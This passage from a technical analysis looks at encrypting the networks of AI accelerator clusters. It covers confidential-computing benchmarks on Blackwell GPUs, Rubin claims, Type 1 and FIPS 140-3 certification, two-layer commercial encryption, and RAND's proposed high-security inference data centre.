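| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Delay of a small write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times |
| Training step, 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | +13% |
| Same model, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | +24% |
| Training step, mixture-of-experts model, 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | +11% |

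The paper reports a loss of about 10% in both collective operations, but its figures work out to 16% and 13%. The total for reads is probably the sum over the 12 sender-receiver pairs among four GPUs. If so, each pair moved about 5.4 Tb/s of encrypted data, 54 times the rate of a KG-142.

Encryption affects small messages most. It added nearly 11 microseconds to a small write, a serious delay for the short exchanges in mixture-of-experts models. The cipher can't be the main cause, because the AES circuit in *RoCE BALBOA* took only 25 nanoseconds. Putting encryption on the chip therefore doesn't guarantee low latency.

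Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown in training to encrypted collective operations. They say the slowdown is larger with 8-bit numbers because faster arithmetic makes communication a bigger share of each step. That explanation doesn't fit their unencrypted runs, in which 8-bit steps took slightly longer than 16-bit steps, so the cause of the larger slowdown is uncertain.

If each step takes 13% longer, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators loses nearly 12% of its computing, equal to the output of almost 12,000 accelerators. This extrapolation is rough, because the test split every layer of the model across all eight GPUs in one server and sent no data outside it.

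The slowdown is smaller when running a finished model. A 229-billion-parameter model lost about 3% of its throughput on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. When Asad and Grunseid used serving software that its developers had not adapted to confidential computing, a single GPU lost 34% to 39%, because it sat idle while each new piece of text was copied out. Asad and Grunseid, who work at a company called Confidential.ai, measured only speed and did not test whether the protection holds.

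### Encryption between racks

The NVLink results do not apply to the scale-out network, because turning on confidential computing on Blackwell disables GPUDirect RDMA, the feature that lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Data for another server must instead go through the CPU at each end.

In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the encrypted path between one GPU and the processor carried about 10 GB/s (80 Gb/s), because a single processor core handles the encryption for each GPU. A separate test measured only 3.5 GB/s. The B200's network port runs at 400 Gb/s, so at 80 Gb/s a fully protected GPU could send data to other racks at a fifth of its normal rate, which is slower than a KG-142 can encrypt. In the earlier example of a training step without overlap, the step would take 6 seconds instead of 2.8.

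Encryption in the network card is also hard to combine with confidential computing. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* calls both IPsec and PSP incompatible with it. The card needs the unencrypted data to encrypt it, but the card is outside the protected environment. A new standard, TDISP, would let a confidential system accept a network card as a trusted device. Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP to restore direct transfers once the hardware and drivers support it, but those on the server they tested did not.

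Nvidia claims much more for Rubin, calling its 72-GPU rack the first rack-scale trusted environment in a document about the system. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every connection among its GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia's document also shows that the new Vera CPU supports confidential computing and that its predecessor, Grace, does not. Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell racks use Grace, so their owners apparently can't get the full protection that Asad and Grunseid tested with Intel CPUs.

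Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports Nvidia's claim of end-to-end encryption at up to 800 Gb/s for traffic beyond the rack. That is half of one Rubin GPU's scale-out rate. It is also the rate of the BlueField-4 processor that four GPUs share, so the claim may not cover traffic between GPUs. No independent test of Rubin's encryption appears to be public.

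### What a Type 1 device adds

In a Type 1 encryptor, separate circuits handle the red (unencrypted) and black (encrypted) sides, and data can pass between them only through the cryptographic module. A commercial network card handles both kinds of data in one chip under one set of firmware. If that firmware has a flaw, or an attacker replaces it, the card can send unencrypted packets to the cable, and nothing downstream will stop them.

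Makers of commercial equipment also tend to favour keeping the network running. Some switches let an administrator configure MACsec so that a port sends traffic unencrypted if key agreement fails. This is convenient during an upgrade, but an evaluator of equipment for classified traffic is unlikely to accept it.

The government controls the keys for Type 1 equipment through its COMSEC system. In confidential computing, trust starts with keys that the chip maker puts into each processor or GPU. A customer who checks an attestation relies on Intel and Nvidia to have kept those keys secret and written sound firmware. A hostile state that obtained the makers' signing keys could present fake hardware as genuine.

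Physical attack is the clearest gap. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial threat models exclude it and that Blackwell depends on the processor to isolate its memory and verify its code. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to tap the connection between a processor and its memory. It extracted attestation keys from Intel's system, the one in Asad and Grunseid's server, and let the team fake the checks on which Nvidia's confidential computing relies. The draft SL5 standard asks for tamper protection around an accelerator's compute cores and memory, wherever data is unencrypted. Such protection is hard to build around a chip that gives off a kilowatt or more of heat.

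### What a FIPS 140-3 validation covers

Makers of commercial equipment often cite validation under FIPS 140-3. The standard covers a *cryptographic module*, which is the hardware, software or firmware that does the encryption, within a boundary the maker defines. An independent laboratory checks that the module implements approved algorithms correctly, restricts who can operate it, protects and erases its keys, and tests itself for faults. The US and Canadian governments review the result.

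The standard has four levels. Level 1 requires almost no physical protection. Level 2 requires features that reveal tampering, such as seals. Level 3, which the SL5 draft sets as its minimum for encryptors between sites, also requires a hardware module to erase its unprotected keys if someone opens it. Level 4 adds protection against extreme temperatures and voltages.

How much assurance a certificate gives depends on the boundary the maker draws. The maker can draw it around a network card's AES circuit and key store and leave out the processor that decides which packets to encrypt, so a card with a valid certificate could still send some packets in the clear. A Type 1 certification, by contrast, covers the complete device. The card's validation also does not cover the radio emissions that TEMPEST addresses, the factory that made the chip or the owner's network configuration, and it applies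 only to the versions the laboratory tested.

### Is commercial encryption enough?

Supporters of commercial encryption can point out that it uses AES with 256-bit keys, a public algorithm that the NSA approves for classified information, so an eavesdropper can't read recorded traffic without the key. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC* calls MACsec and IPsec proven and widely deployed. No certified devices exist for these speeds, so the realistic alternative to commercial encryption inside a cluster is no encryption, which the nuclear laboratories appear to accept in their machine rooms. Encrypting at full speed in the chip would at least protect against cable taps and forged packets without adding 100,000 boxes.

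Some security specialists also favour confidential computing. RAND's 2024 report on protecting model parameters strongly recommends it, when available, for models that need the report's two highest security levels, according to Irregular, an AI security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

The argument against is that capable states seldom attack a good cipher directly when they can steal a key, corrupt a firmware update or recruit a technician. Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft SL5 standard assumes such an attacker, warn that someone who modifies a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. In a cluster with 100,000 identical network cards, every card would have the same flaw. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US policy institute IAPS, concludes that AI data centres are not on track to be secure against advanced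 states. Even VentureBeat's enthusiastic article on Rubin acknowledges that confidential hardware alone won't stop a determined adversary.

The value of a Type 1 encryptor depends largely on where the cable runs. In a guarded hall, a spy who reaches the cable can usually reach the servers too, so the device's extra assurance adds little. On a line across open country, the spy can reach only the encrypted traffic, but can record it for years and look for any mistake in the implementation. Speeds on such lines are low enough for certified devices. Commercial chips are weakest against people who can touch or reprogram the machines, and a certified encryptor on the cable would not stop those people either. The argument for higher assurance inside the cluster therefore applies mainly to the accelerators, network cards and switches themselves.

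### A certified block inside the network card

The most direct way to combine the two would be to put an NSA-certified encryption circuit into an ordinary network card. Some secure radios already contain a certified module, and in the early 2000s the US company Harris sold the SecNet 11, a laptop Wi-Fi card with Type 1 encryption for information up to Secret. It ran at no more than 11 Mb/s, but it shows that the NSA will certify encryption on a card.

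A Rubin GPU would need 1.6 Tb/s of encryption in each direction, or about 13 AES pipelines each way at 1 GHz. These would take up a small part of a modern chip, and the maker could spread the design cost over every card it sold. One encryption block per accelerator would also replace the end-to-end design's external encryptors and their racks and power supplies.

The rest of the card is a problem because its firmware and memory circuits handle the data before encryption. The NSA would have to examine them as well or be satisfied that they could not leak it. A maker could simplify this by making the encryption block a separate chip, with its own port for loading keys, as the last stage before the cable, so that nothing unencrypted could leave through the cable. But if the chip encrypted whole frames, it would hide the headers that switches need. To leave those headers readable, it would have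 to process the transport protocol, which would give the NSA more to examine.

Certification could also leave the cards out of date. If a card took four years to certify, roughly the time General Dynamics has already spent on its 400 Gb/s module, and Nvidia kept doubling its scale-out rate every two years, the card would be a quarter as fast as the newest one when it reached customers. The owner would also have to track 100,000 cards individually if the government classed each one as a controlled cryptographic item.

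### Two layers of commercial encryption

The NSA already accepts commercial products for classified traffic under its Commercial Solutions for Classified programme. The customer encrypts everything twice, using independent layers of approved equipment. The NSA publishes the designs and a list of eligible products, and for links between sites each layer can be IPsec or MACsec. The programme serves US government users and their contractors, but any developer could copy the two-layer approach, as the SL5 draft does for links between facilities.

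The benefit depends on independence. If the chance that an attacker breaks one layer is *p*, and a flaw common to both layers exists with probability *c*, then

chance of breaking both = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*².

Suppose *p* is 10%. With no common flaw, the attacker succeeds 1% of the time. A 5% chance of a common flaw raises that to about 6%, and most of the risk then comes from what the layers share, which might include a software library, a chip supplier or an administrator who controls both sets of keys.

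A cluster could put two layers of encryption on its cables by combining TSS between network cards with MACsec between switch ports. Together they would use roughly 2% of bandwidth for large packets. Inside each switch, only the TSS layer would remain. Two layers along the whole path would require the GPU to encrypt the data before handing it to the network card, and Blackwell's confidential mode does not let the card fetch data from the GPU directly. The layers are also hard to make independent when one company makes the GPUs, cards and switches, as Nvidia does, though an owner could buy the switches elsewhere.

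### Small verified parts and RAND's inference data centre

Engineers can also make the critical parts small and simple enough to prove correct. In *formal verification*, they specify precisely what a component must do, then prove mathematically that the design always does it, usually with software checking the proof. For an encryptor, they might prove that no unencrypted packet can reach the black port and that a nonce never repeats under one key.

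Formal proof takes a great deal of work, so the size of the system matters. The team that verified the seL4 operating-system kernel in 2009 spent about 20 person-years on the proof for about 8,700 lines of code. Verifying all the firmware and drivers of a modern network card this way would be impractical. A proof also covers the design and not the physical chip, so it can't rule out a modified part, a tapped memory bus or a leak through radio emissions.

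RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) applies this approach to an entire facility. It proposes a purpose-built site at Security Level 5, meant to protect a trained model from the most advanced states while the model answers requests. Designers would include only the features the site needs, from the first concept down to the circuits, and would use formal methods for the parts that most need assurance.

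The design divides the system into strictly separated partitions, so that an attacker who breaks into one does not automatically control the others. *Data diodes* between the partitions let data through in one direction only. A common kind is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software fault can send anything back. Formally verified protocols govern what the partitions may exchange.

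A diode suits the parameters of a finished model well, because they have to enter the site and never need to leave. The model's answers do have to leave, and a diode on that path stops an attacker from sending commands in through it but would not stop stolen parameters from going out. Protection against that theft has to come from the verified protocols, and a cap on outbound bandwidth would help.

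RAND argues that operators could build such a site today with proven technology, and it recommends starting detailed design and prototyping. It acknowledges serious limits, including little outside connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so it recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

RAND's proposal covers inference, not training, and its restrictions would be much harder to accept in a training cluster. Researchers change their code constantly, so fixed software would stop much of their work. New training data has to be brought into the cluster, and Thiergart and colleagues treat that data as a possible route for attack. Maintenance staff also need frequent access to a cluster of 100,000 accelerators.

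Diodes can't separate the accelerators from one another either, because every accelerator both sends and receives in an all-reduce, and RDMA depends on acknowledgements from the far end. Two diodes in opposite directions would restore the two-way link and the path an attacker needs. Diodes would still be useful at the edge of a training site, where data could enter through them and finished models could leave on encrypted disks. The network between the accelerators would have to rely on commercial encryption, physical protection or both.
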